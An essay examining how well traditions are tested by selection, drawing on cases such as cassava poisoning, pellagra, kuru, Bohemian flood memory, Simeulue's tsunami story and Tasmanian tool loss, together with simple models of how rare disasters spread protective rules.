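Portuguese traders brought manioc from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century, and Africans carried it inland over the next two or three hundred years (Carter, Fresco and colleagues, 1997, *Introduction and diffusion of cassava in Africa*). The Amazonian method of preparing it apparently did not come with it. Nweke writes that people in the Congo at first kept the crop as a famine reserve and simply sliced and boiled it.

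Konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs, still occurs in parts of Africa among people who have lived for several weeks on badly processed bitter manioc and little protein. An Italian doctor named Trolli first described it in the Belgian Congo about eighty years before Nzwalo and Cliff's 2011 review, *Konzo*. The review counts 6,788 reported cases up to 2009, but unofficial reports put the number in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone at 100,000 in 2000. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich presents the poisoning as a result of people adopting a crop without the traditional way of processing it.

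That is only partly right, because African farmers developed traditions of their own. They soak cassava roots, dry them in the sun, ferment them in heaps, or grate and roast them. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* describes the recommended practice in Kahemba, a district of the Congo with repeated outbreaks, as soaking the roots for three or four nights and drying them for a day or two. In forest zones, where there is too little sun to dry roots properly, farmers plant more of the sweet varieties. Nobody seems to know how much of this came from copying and how much from reasoning, but farmers had plenty of chances to do both over four centuries of daily meals.

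Konzo appears when people are pushed outside the conditions in which these methods work. During a severe drought in 1981, more than 1,000 people in Mozambique's Nampula province developed it. The physician Hans Rosling investigated. In his account, which a reader quotes beneath Mercier and Morin's essay, everyone knew that manioc needed three days of processing, so nobody had ever heard of a poisoning. That year the harvest failed and the government paid record prices for processed manioc. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

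Nzwalo and Cliff note that drought can raise the cyanide in the roots beyond what the usual processing removes, even when the cook takes no shortcuts. The body also needs sulphur from protein to break cyanide down, and manioc contains very little. In outbreaks in three countries, people of the same ethnic group living only five kilometres away had almost no konzo, and *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* attributes this to fish or forest animals in their diet. A method can therefore look safe for generations because people eat fish with their manioc, though nothing in the tradition mentions fish. When the fish runs out, the same method no longer protects them.

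This mismatch arises within a single bad year. The practice suits ordinary rainfall, prices and diets, the conditions in which it was mostly tried. Konzo fits Hayek's remark about rare disruptions rather well.

### Maize without lime

Maize is a simpler case, because the crop was taken abroad without a practice that worked. Native American cooks treated maize with lime, lye or wood ash. These alkalis free niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise extract from the grain. People who live mostly on untreated maize develop pellagra, a disease that inflames the skin, causes diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill.

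Europeans adopted maize but not the practice of cooking it with lime. A Spanish doctor, Gaspar Casal, described pellagra in 1735, and the disease later spread to Italy, France, central Europe, Romania and Turkey, according to *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe*. In the United States, it was epidemic in the South from 1906. By 1940 there had been about 3 million cases and 100,000 deaths, according to the medical history *Pellagra*.

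Most American doctors at first suspected an infection, because the disease was worst in crowded asylums, prisons and orphanages. Joseph Goldberger of the Public Health Service took over the inquiry in 1914. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* describes how he noticed almost at once that the staff of these institutions never caught it. He had two orphanages and an old people's home replace the maize diet with meat, milk and vegetables. The sick recovered and the healthy stayed well. In 1915 he produced the disease by putting eleven prison volunteers on a maize diet in return for their release afterwards.

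Many of Goldberger's colleagues were not persuaded. *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) reports a sharp argument among Southern doctors, in which one colleague remarked that the diet Goldberger had used to cause pellagra was almost exactly what every poor person in the South ate. Conrad Elvehjem identified the missing vitamin, niacin, two decades later. Adding it to flour and cereals then nearly wiped out the disease in the United States, as *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium* notes.

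About 200 years passed between Casal's description and the identification of niacin, and the American remedy came from deliberate research. The old practice of treating maize with lime would have worked at any time in those two centuries if anyone had known to copy it. Selection was unlikely to spread the practice, because people who ate maize without lime had no neighbours who used lime and stayed well. Their healthy neighbours were mostly richer and ate meat, which the poor could not afford.

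Native American cooks may not have needed to notice pellagra to prevent it. Lime loosens the skin of the kernel and helps dough hold together, so it was worth using for cooking alone. European millers could grind the grain dry, so they had no such reason to use lime. As with the Tukanoans' sourdough, a practice kept for convenience may also have protected people without their knowing it, and that protection was lost when the practice was no longer convenient.

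### Spices and the problem of neighbours

Hot countries tend to have spicy food, and many spices kill bacteria. In 1998, Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman proposed that people in hot countries use more spices because meat spoils faster in the heat and spices protect those who eat it. Henrich and Henrich cite this as an example of cultural adaptation, alongside treated maize. The proposed function is plausible and seems to fit the pattern across countries.

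In 2021, Lindell Bromham and colleagues re-examined the pattern and found little evidence for the claim. *Neighbours and relatives* explains the problem with treating nearby countries as independent results. Thailand and Laos, for instance, have similar cooking, but also similar climates, wealth and health, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. Such similarities between nearby countries can explain the links between spice, temperature and disease.

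The idea may still be true, though perhaps people simply like spices. *Neighbours and relatives* finds nothing unreasonable in the idea, and says that counting spices per recipe may be a poor measure, since a lot of chilli could have more effect than a pinch of six other spices. A better approach would be to predict something new, such as where other antimicrobial ingredients should turn up. *No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism* looked for a different benefit across 36 countries and found that rates of almost all gastrointestinal cancers were unrelated to spice use.

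The same caution applies in Fiji. In the early 1930s, an ethnographer working at the other end of the archipelago recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and moray eels under the same Fijian name that the Yasawans use. This suggests that the taboos are old and stable, but the two groups are branches of one people, so their taboos don't count as two separate discoveries.

### Kuru and the cost of delay

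In 1971 the men of Irakia set out to copy the success with pigs of the Fore of Papua New Guinea. By then the Fore had lost a large part of their population to kuru, a fatal brain disease that spread through their custom of eating dead relatives at funerals. Kuru had appeared in the region early in the twentieth century, probably before 1920.

Kuru killed about 1,000 people from 1957 to 1961 alone (Alpers 2008, *The epidemiology of kuru*). In the 1950s and 1960s it killed roughly a quarter of the women in the South Fore, and *The changing face of kuru* describes villages with few surviving women of marriageable age. The Fore mistakenly blamed sorcery. The true cause was almost impossible to see from inside a village because the disease can take decades to develop. The last known patient died in 2009, about half a century after the feasts stopped.

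Cannibalism among the Fore ended because Australian officials and missionaries disapproved of it and suppressed it in the 1950s, not because of selection or research. They knew nothing about its medical risks, but their intervention helped the Fore survive. The anthropologists Robert and Shirley Glasse did not suggest until 1961–63 that cannibalism might spread kuru. By then the evidence was already building up, since almost no South Fore child born after 1954 developed the disease, a pattern that *Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease* treats as strong support for the Glasses' explanation.

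The feasts may have been harmless before the first infection. If so, their long record of safety was real, but it stopped being a useful guide once kuru arrived. Group selection might eventually have ended the feasts, as villages without women shrank and others took their land, but it had not done so after about forty years.

A harmful practice can spread widely when its effects are delayed. Suppose a new practice is so attractive that the number of households using it doubles every three years, but it kills people twelve years after they take it up. By the time the first household falls ill, the number using it will have grown sixteenfold. Until then, anyone who copies successful neighbours will see no harm from the practice. If it killed within a day, as the worst-prepared manioc can, it would hardly spread beyond the first household.

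Delay matters less if there is also an early warning. Bitter manioc tastes bad long before it cripples anyone, so cooks can respond to the taste and avoid a danger they have never seen. Boiled manioc with a little cyanide left in it gives no such warning, and neither did the food at a Fore funeral. Some harm is also too slight to notice. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that children in konzo districts score worse on cognitive tests even when they don't have konzo. A mother cannot see how her child would have developed on safer flour, so villagers are unlikely to correct this through experience.

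Research can find such harm, but people may not act on the findings. Scientists have developed a cheap way to remove more cyanide from manioc flour by wetting it and letting it stand before cooking. In a district of the Congo where konzo breaks out every year, 68 to 94 per cent of households in the villages that learned the method adopted it. In two Mozambican villages with past outbreaks, the figure was 30 to 40 per cent, and in another it was lower still. Women there see little point in the extra work because there are few or no new cases in years of normal rain, according to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, but the next drought will be just as dangerous for them as the last one.

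## How many trials a rule needs

A Tukanoan household tests its way of preparing manioc hundreds of times a year. A rule for surviving great floods may be tested only once in ten lifetimes, and rules for preventing world wars have had few tests because world wars are rare. A long history is therefore good evidence for the manioc method but not for the other rules, and the cutoff lies somewhere between them.

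In *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* (1975), the American psychologist Donald Campbell tries to specify what selection needs before it can improve an institution. He objects to people who assume that the long rise of human societies will continue, and wants to know whether the process that produced it is still operating. Natural selection, he writes, is "a tedious process requiring a very patient environment". It needs pressure in the same direction for a very long time and a population of units large enough for selection to work statistically. Each innovation must also leave its surroundings almost unchanged, because otherwise the next one is selected under different conditions.

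Campbell says selection is much more likely to be working on neighbourhood laundries than on nations, partly because a laundry can change what it does without changing its environment much. If one laundry starts opening on Sundays, the city still has about as much laundry to be done, and the owner can find out within months whether Sunday opening pays. If a great power builds a new kind of missile, its rivals respond with missiles and alliances, so its generals never learn how well the missile would have worked under the conditions they ordered it for. The laundry gets negative feedback, which corrects errors, while Campbell thinks the great powers may get something closer to runaway positive feedback. He also thinks there are probably too few nations for selection to work on them at all.

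In *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution* (1975), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Campbell criticized his colleagues for their hostility to religious morality. He argued that traditional recipes for living had survived hundreds of generations and might well be better tested than anything psychiatrists had to offer. But he thought selection must have worked consistently for "hundreds and hundreds of years" to produce them, and he called it a truism that what evolution produces is "always wisdom about past worlds". His example of an outdated tradition was military patriotism, which every society had evolved but which, in his judgement, modern weapons had made obsolete. He believed most other traditions were still valid, but admitted that this too was questionable, because social scientists understood past selection too poorly to be certain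 when the world had changed.

He found the case for selection most convincing for tools and weapons, because the owner of a bad spear sees it fail. For moral rules and forms of government, he relied on indirect evidence. Societies with cities, stored food and a division of labour arose independently about six times, from Peru to China, and something similar happened twelve times among the social insects. Six origins are enough to suggest that more than chance was at work, but far too few to show that selection has refined the details.

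### Counting the disasters

Campbell gives conditions but no count of trials. An invented example gives a rough idea of the number and of what it depends on.

Suppose a region has 1,000 villages, and ten of them have a rule that protects them completely against a certain kind of disaster. Each disaster destroys two-fifths of the villages without the rule, so the first leaves all ten villages with the rule and 594 of the 990 without it. The surviving villages then start new ones, which keep the customs of their parent villages, until the region is full again. Each disaster raises the ratio of villages with the rule to villages without it by a factor of 1.67.

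In general, a disaster that destroys a share *d* of the unprotected groups multiplies the odds of finding the rule by 1/(1 − *d*). For the rule to spread from 1 per cent of groups to 99 per cent, the odds must go from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. The number of disasters needed is therefore:

*n* = ln(9,801) / −ln(1 − *d*)

| Share of unprotected groups destroyed each time | Disasters until half of groups have the rule | Disasters until 99% have it |
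|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 88 |
| 40% | 9 | 18 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 |

Severe disasters spread the rule quickly if somebody already has it. Milder ones take a very long time to spread it if they are also rare. If the disaster that destroys 40 per cent of unprotected villages comes once in 40 generations, or about every 1,000 years, eighteen of them would take about 18,000 years. Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, argue that farming was impossible before about 11,500 years ago because the climate was too dry and unstable, so no tradition of village farming has had that long.

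The example also makes selection look more effective than it usually is. Few rules protect a group completely, and a rule that only halves the losses, from 40 to 20 per cent, needs 32 disasters instead of 18. Luck also matters, because groups with such a rule can still be destroyed. With 10,000 groups, a hundred have the rule at the start, and some of those will almost certainly survive. With 200 groups, roughly the number of countries in the world, only two have it, and there is a 1 in 25 chance that the first disaster destroys both.

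Forgetting is a bigger problem. Between disasters the rule has no visible effect, and some groups will drop it. While the rule is rare, a disaster that destroys 40 per cent of the other groups raises its share by a factor of about 1.67. But if 1.3 per cent of the groups with the rule drop it each generation, about two-fifths will have done so after 40 generations, which cancels the gain. If they drop it any faster, the rule eventually disappears. If the same disaster struck every generation, the rule could survive until about 40 per cent of its holders dropped it each time. Hayek suggested that selection may not account for rare lethal events, and in this example the disaster's rarity alone makes the rule about thirty times more vulnerable to forgetting. Researchers would have to measure whether real societies forget more slowly than 1.3 per cent per generation.

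A rule that is a burden to keep faces the same limit. If building dykes slows a village's growth by 1.3 per cent per generation compared with its neighbours, that is enough to cancel the benefit of surviving a flood every 1,000 years, even if nobody forgets anything.

This calculation is impossible with a single worldwide group, because there are no odds to multiply. If the group survives a danger, nobody can tell whether its rules saved it, since no group without those rules faced the same danger. Cities and firms within the group can still learn from each other's local disasters. But groups count as separate trials only if one can fail while another survives, so 200 countries facing a danger that would destroy them all together count as one trial.

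### Clan wars in New Guinea

The best-known attempt to measure selection between groups is *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They collected ethnographers' reports of wars between clans in New Guinea and calculated how often clans ceased to exist.

Turchin summarises the results in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, one of the strongest cases, an estimated 35 per cent of men died of war-related causes, and 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples in the study, the rate of disappearance ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent per generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. From such rates, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom that benefits its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

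The formula from the invented example gives a similar answer. If losses occurred at the median rate and fell only on clans without the custom, the custom would spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans in about 24 generations, or 600 years. At the highest rate this would take about 300 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. These times are for a danger that came every generation. If the danger were just as destructive but came once in ten generations, the custom would take ten times as long to spread, even if nobody forgot it in the meantime.

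The estimate is also for a single custom. Selection can act on several customs at once, but a clan wins or loses as a whole, so a good marriage rule may disappear because the clan that had it also had a bad way of choosing war leaders. An institution made of many parts could therefore take longer to evolve than any one part would alone.

The study also didn't establish which customs won. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), two of whom had worked on it, acknowledge that the New Guinea cases contain little information about the cultural traits that selection might have favoured. Clans disappeared fast enough for selection to work, but a clan may have lost because it was small or unlucky, so the figures don't show that selection improved anything. If clans with a useful custom die out at 10 per cent per generation, and the rest at 20 per cent, the custom takes about 37 generations, or more than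 900 years, to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans.

"Extinction" here mostly means that a clan broke up. Most of the losers survived and fled to join relatives in other clans. If selection had been working on genes, these refugees would have carried their genes into the winning clans and blurred the genetic differences between clans. But a beaten clan's customs can vanish even when most of its members survive, because newcomers tend to conform to local ways and their hosts may punish them if they don't.

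Richerson and colleagues describe a case in which the winning custom is known, that of the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced how their different rules about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, led the Nuer to maintain larger tribes. Larger tribes could send more men to a fight, and the Nuer expanded rapidly against the Dinka in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, absorbing many Dinka families. This is good evidence that a marriage rule can affect which group wins. But the evidence comes only from fights with the Dinka, so we can't tell from it how the rule would do in a drought or a cattle plague.

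Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how states arise, raises a problem about scale. The Mae Enga are one of several dialect groups among the Enga, each made up of tribes, which are divided into clans. The wars that destroyed clans were mostly fought between clans of the same people. When one Enga clan drives out another, a custom that all the Enga share becomes no more or less common. Whole peoples hardly ever disappeared. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that competition between its peoples was weak, and he attributes this to mountains and forest that kept the fighting local. On the open Eurasian steppe, speakers of Iranian languages gave way to Turkic and Mongolic peoples, and the Russians later spread along its northern edge. Whole peoples did compete there, but this produced only a few great replacements in 3,000 years.

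A count of wars can greatly overstate how much a rule has been tested, because a war doesn't test a rule that every party to it has. Modern states share many institutions, including ministries, standing armies and central banks, so a war between two of them provides little evidence about those institutions.

### Copying instead of dying

Defenders of cultural group selection reply with the good point that rules also spread by imitation, as the Fore's pig-keeping spread to Irakia. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) say in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that new norms and practices often spread through a population in less than a generation. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Richerson presents a model in which norms that are good for the group spread quickly because people imitate those who are doing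 well, including people in other groups. Imitation can also combine good norms that arose separately, which is hard when groups replace one another.

Boyd and colleagues defended this kind of model against the biologist Laurent Lehmann and his collaborators, who had built models in which culture makes cooperation harder to evolve. Who is right depends on whether people copy the successful strongly enough to outweigh the mixing of ideas between groups. If they do, neighbouring groups can keep different norms for a long time instead of becoming alike, and selection can act on the differences.

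The simulation that Boyd and colleagues ran to make the point works as follows:

1. There are 500 groups of 100 people and two possible norms. Half of the groups begin with everyone following one norm, and half with everyone following the other.
2. Each norm pays better where most people already follow it, like driving on the left.
3. Each person compares himself with somebody else, who comes from another group 2 per cent of the time.
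4. He adopts that person's norm with probability ½[1 + β × (the other's pay-off − his own)], so a larger β means that he pays more attention to success.

The share of variation that lies between groups soon falls to about 0.2 when β is 0.01, but stays at about 0.8 when β is 0.5. Boyd and colleagues think the evidence on how people learn and how fast innovations spread supports strong copying. Neither norm was better for the group in this run, so it shows that differences between groups can last but doesn't show that a better norm would prevail.

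Copying also requires that people can see what the successful group does. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with two imagined cases among gangs of lobstermen. Antennas on boats show that a gang uses radios, so its neighbours may copy them. Neighbours can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it might spread only as gangs without it fail. Much of what makes a court or a treaty work is also hard for outsiders to see.

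The success must also come from the thing people copy. Campbell calls imitation a "vicarious selector" because people judge a group's organisation by the group's apparent success instead of testing it directly, and he says this can obviously go wrong. Rare dangers make it go wrong in a predictable way. In the simulation, people see pay-offs in every round. But villages that save the cost of a dyke look slightly richer in every year without a flood, so the better people are at copying success, the faster they will give up their dykes.

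After a flood, the same skill is a great advantage. If survivors see that the villages with dykes are still standing, they may all build dykes within a generation, so one flood could spread the rule as widely as eighteen would without copying. This works only if somebody had the rule beforehand, somebody without it survived, and both can see what made the difference.

Copying also makes institutions look better tested than they are. Richerson and Boyd estimate that states arose independently perhaps ten or so times, and farming at least seven. Most societies got most of their complex institutions from others. China, Japan and India, for instance, borrowed many technical and organisational methods from the West under the pressure of its power. If 150 countries have a similar kind of ministry, that may be one invention and 149 copies. Each copy does then face its own trials, so if a borrowed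 institution has lasted through wars and famines in very different countries, that is some evidence that it can withstand wars and famines, but not other kinds of shock.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people adopt their group's norms as obediently as they do in the models. He thinks they evaluate norms, design them and reshape them where they can, out of self-interest. Because a person's fortunes often depend on the group's, the resulting rules are frequently good for the group too, especially when groups are in conflict. If Smith is right, a rule may improve after very few trials, or before the first one, because someone has thought about it. The reason to trust such a rule is then the thinking behind it, as with Steele's bicycle. It also matters who did the thinking, since the people best placed to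 shape a rule may have shaped it to benefit themselves.

### Hanson on drifting norms

Both kinds of selection may be weaker now, as the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compares cultural evolution to driving. A car stays on the road only if its speed, the bends ahead and the driver's reaction time all stay within certain limits. In his view, a culture stays adapted only if there are enough different cultures, and strong enough selection among them, to keep up with changes in the environment and with the culture's own drift, meaning changes unrelated to what works.

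Three hundred years ago, he says, all of this looked healthy. The world's population doubled about once every 1,000 years, so conditions changed slowly. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely independent and reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease put them under constant pressure. When one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into a single world culture. Cultures rarely die, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

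Hanson thinks cultural evolution continues in technology and business, where he sees record rates of innovation. A firm can try a new machine or a new way of paying its staff without asking anybody. He worries about norms that one person cannot easily change, such as what earns respect or how many children a couple should have. Some of these may change at random. Others may slide back towards human nature once nothing prevents it, and he suggests that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less work, religion and war. Falling fertility is his main example. He also finds it plausible that drift is causing growing mental illness, overcomplicated law and excessive spending on medicine and education.

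If these trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have been doubling every twenty years, would become dominant within a few centuries. At that rate, a population grows about 33,000-fold in 300 years. He has no attractive remedy. Splitting the world into isolated groups would restore variety but greatly reduce innovation. A return of poverty, war and disease might also help, he says, but at "obviously severe costs".

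Hanson's argument is bold, but the evidence for it is thin. He lists trends that drift could explain but does not measure drift, and most of the trends have other possible causes. Law, for example, may have become more complicated because there are more things to regulate. He concedes in *Cultural Network Structure*, another post on the blog, that "variety" is a sloppy way to describe what he has in mind. The world monoculture may also be less complete than he suggests, since opinion surveys still find substantial differences in norms between neighbouring countries.

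Hanson's account of the past is also open to doubt. The New Guinea evidence supports him on clans, which did disappear quickly, but not on whole cultures, which mostly persisted through centuries of war. Neighbours did not replace the Fore even during the decades when kuru was killing them. If selection among whole cultures was usually slow, less has been lost than Hanson suggests. Smith's point is another objection to Hanson, because people who can evaluate their norms can change them before their culture dies. Hanson could answer that activists do exactly this, but judge norms by standards that have themselves drifted.

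Hanson uses "maladaptive" to describe whatever keeps a lineage from lasting, but a couple who want two children probably wouldn't see their choice as a malfunction. He replies that lineages that die out can't achieve anything else in the long run either. That is fair over several centuries. But a society's birth rate is a poor guide to whether its building codes will withstand an earthquake next year, and a society can get better at surviving disasters while having fewer and fewer children.

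Even a weak version of Hanson's argument should change how people count a rule's age. A court or a parliament may be 700 years old, but if reformers rewrote its powers in 1900, the present version has been through only about five generations. In a rich and peaceful country, there may have been hardly any occasions in that time when a bad rule would have destroyed the country or even led it to copy a neighbour. Restoring Hanson's hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures would not supply the missing trials for a new danger, because those cultures often faced famine, plague and raiders but never anything that could have killed all of them in the same year.

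## Whether societies remember rare disasters

A disaster can teach a society something only if people survive it and their descendants still act on the lesson when the next one comes. In the invented region of 1,000 villages, a rule that protected against a rare disaster died out if more than about 1.3 per cent of the villages that held it dropped it each generation. Evidence from Central Europe suggests that real societies may forget much faster than that.

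### Floods in Bohemia

In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied where people founded towns and villages before and after great floods on the Vltava, which runs through Prague. They picked seven floods between 1118 and 1845. One of their criteria was a flow of more than 4,000 cubic metres a second at Prague, where the river normally carries about 145.

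Their sample contains 1,293 settlements across the present Czech Republic. A village may exist for generations before anyone mentions it in writing, so for the Middle Ages they used only places that archaeologists had dated to within a century. For the period from 1600 on, they relied on written records, because seventeenth-century tax registers listed even small hamlets. They then measured how high the centre of each settlement lies above the nearest watercourse.

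In the 25 years after a flood, people founded villages higher above the water than in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years they went back to about the old height, which did not change further over the following two generations. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, and that a lesson fades unless something repeats it about once a generation. The seven floods they studied were 61 to 224 years apart, so on this account people had stopped heeding each flood by the time the next one came.

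The comparison region weakens this conclusion. Fanta and colleagues used the part of the country outside the Vltava basin as a control, but people there also began founding villages on higher ground, and the shift was larger. They reply that many of the same floods struck there too. That is probably true, but it leaves no unflooded region for comparison, and other events could have caused the pattern. For example, the flood of 1655 came seven years after the Thirty Years' War, which had emptied many Bohemian villages. Their other measure gives less support, since among 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share founded inside the zone was not significantly lower after floods than before.

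People may also have remembered the floods. A farmer needs water every day, while a great flood comes once in several generations, and Fanta and colleagues accept that founders may have knowingly taken on the risk of floods to live near water. Whether people have forgotten a rule or just stopped following it makes little difference to anyone relying on it, but it affects the remedy, because a reminder won't help people who have already considered the risk.

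Physical reminders may slow the forgetting. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 major floods in those two years, of which only one, the Magdalena Flood, stayed in public memory, possibly because people in German towns fixed flood marks and plaques to well-known buildings after it. Nobody put up marks in Prague for the Candlemas Flood. Chroniclers may also have given the Magdalena Flood more attention than the floods that followed closely. Writing alone seems to do less, since Fanta and colleagues doubt that chronicles affected where ordinary people built.

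### The tsunami story on Simeulue

On Simeulue, an Indonesian island off the coast of Sumatra, the memory of an earlier tsunami lasted almost a century. The earthquake of 26 December 2004 began about 40 kilometres from the island's northern tip. *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that the tsunami killed only 7 of the island's 78,128 people. ADRC, a disaster-reduction centre in Japan, gives 8 deaths, and the United Nations gives 35, including people the earthquake killed. *Ethnic groups' response to the 26 December 2004 earthquake and tsunami* (Gaillard, Clavé and colleagues, 2008) gives 44. Even at the highest count, fewer than one islander in 1,700 died, while about 170,000 people died on the northern end of Sumatra.

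The islanders credit a story about 1907, when an earlier tsunami devastated Simeulue. According to the legend, it killed up to 70 per cent of the population and left bodies in the tops of coconut trees. Nobody knows the true toll, though newspapers at the time reported hundreds of deaths. Islanders call such a wave *smong*, and the story includes an instruction to run to the hills if the ground shakes hard for more than about a minute. Every survivor McAdoo and colleagues interviewed on the island knew it.

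In Langi, a northern village of about 800 people, the wave arrived eight minutes after the shaking stopped. It was 10 to 15 metres high and left only the foundations of the houses, but nobody died because the residents had climbed to ground 30 metres above the sea. A modern warning system would not have warned them in time, because analysing the data takes at least ten minutes.

*Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* (Sutton, Paton and colleagues, 2020) describes grandmothers doing much of the teaching. They told and sang the story for over a hundred years. In 2016, an islander told Sutton and colleagues about hearing it from a grandmother at bedtime. PreventionWeb's *How a century old local story saved thousands of lives* describes an islander named Almahdi who was away from home in 2004. He shouted "smong" at the people around him, but none of them knew the word,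 and many were dead within the hour.

It is less certain how much of the difference in deaths the story explains. McAdoo and colleagues contrast Simeulue with Jantang, a mainland community of about 10,000. By some reports Jantang lost well over half its people, although the first wave took 20 minutes to arrive. None of the four survivors they met there had connected earthquakes with tsunamis. But Jantang was also in a war zone. Many residents took the noise of the sea for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did when shooting started. Even people who recognised the danger might have hesitated to run into hills where rebels were known to hide.

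Gaillard and colleagues also think the islanders' tradition mattered, but they trace the different death tolls partly to the armed conflict and the region's history and political economy. Islanders knew from the story that they should run, and running was a good option because Simeulue had been spared most of the fighting and high ground was close to the shore.

### Why one memory lasted

The people of Simeulue kept a rule about when to run, but they went on living by the water. In an ADRC survey of 500 homes on the island, 329 stood within 100 metres of the sea. Judging the islanders by the Bohemian measure, the height of new villages, would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that they had forgotten 1907. Bohemian villagers may also have had good rules for escaping floods, which this measure would not reveal.

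This is probably in large part because living away from the water is a burden every day, whereas running uphill takes a few hours and is necessary only after a strong earthquake. Strong earthquakes also provide the repetition that Fanta and colleagues think a memory needs. Villagers in Langi evacuate every two or three years, nearly always without a tsunami, and regard each false alarm as practice. At that rate, they would have practiced 30 to 50 times between 1907 and 2004. A Bohemian village had no comparable drill for a flood that came once in a century.

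The lesson was also short. *What's in a name* traces the islanders' survival to a story built around a single word, which covers how to recognise the danger and what to do. Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* notes that the islanders' history merged two separate earthquakes into one. The mistake did no harm, because people can know when to run without knowing how many earthquakes there were. A more complicated lesson, such as the exact limits of a flood zone, would be harder to keep in a song.

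Simeulue became famous because its oral tradition worked, and nobody has counted the coastal communities that once had such a story and lost it. This one success shows that an oral tradition can preserve a rule for 97 years, but not how often that happens. The rule was also easier to discover than rules for many other threats. Those who lived through the 1907 disaster had felt the ground shake and then seen the wave, so they could work out the rule from one event without waiting for selection among villages.

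### Skills lost in Tasmania

People can also lose skills they need all the time. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich argues that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears.

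Archaeological finds suggest that Tasmanians had lost some of their technology, not just failed to invent more. At Rocky Cape there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools and fish bones then disappeared. Europeans later recorded Tasmanians' disgust at the idea of eating fish. But the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, and Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on them.

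His explanation starts from imperfect copying:

1. Each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one, such as the best maker of nets.
2. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α.
3. Copies vary, by an amount β, so luck or experiment makes a few of them better than the original.
4. The next generation copies the best of these. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that at least one has surpassed the old master.

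If *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, average skill changes each generation by:

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows when the result is positive and decays when it is negative. If β is 1, a hard skill with an α of 8 needs about 1,700 learners to sustain it, while an easier one with an α of 5 needs only about 83. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the hard skill begins to decay while the easy one keeps improving. Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were learning a given skill at any time, and he notes that their stone tools improved during the period when bone tools vanished.

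A harsh climate does not explain the losses well. Tierra del Fuego is colder than Tasmania, and its people also hunted seals and gathered shellfish, but they had bows, nets, sewn clothing and good canoes. Henrich points out that there were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and that the Fuegians stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the history. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the effect of population size disappears in simulations where everyone does so. They also say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which was easier than weaving the baskets or building the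 bark canoes that Tasmanians continued to make. If people had been losing their hardest skills, they should not have lost bone points while keeping baskets and canoes. Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and six found no effect of population size.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), answer that people don't have to copy the best all the time. If they sometimes copy the best and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly, but maintaining it takes the same number of learners. They cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better connected groups kept more skill. They also object that most of the negative studies counted the people in each group, when they should have counted everyone who exchanges knowledge, including people in other groups.

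This is a good defence of the model, but not of the Tasmanian example. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to their point about contact. In one of its simulations, an isolated group of 200 people kept about 40 tools. With very rare visits to and from a group of 400, it kept about 135, partly because a tool that one group lost could return from the other. Such visits would be almost impossible to detect in the archaeological record, which makes the theory hard to test.

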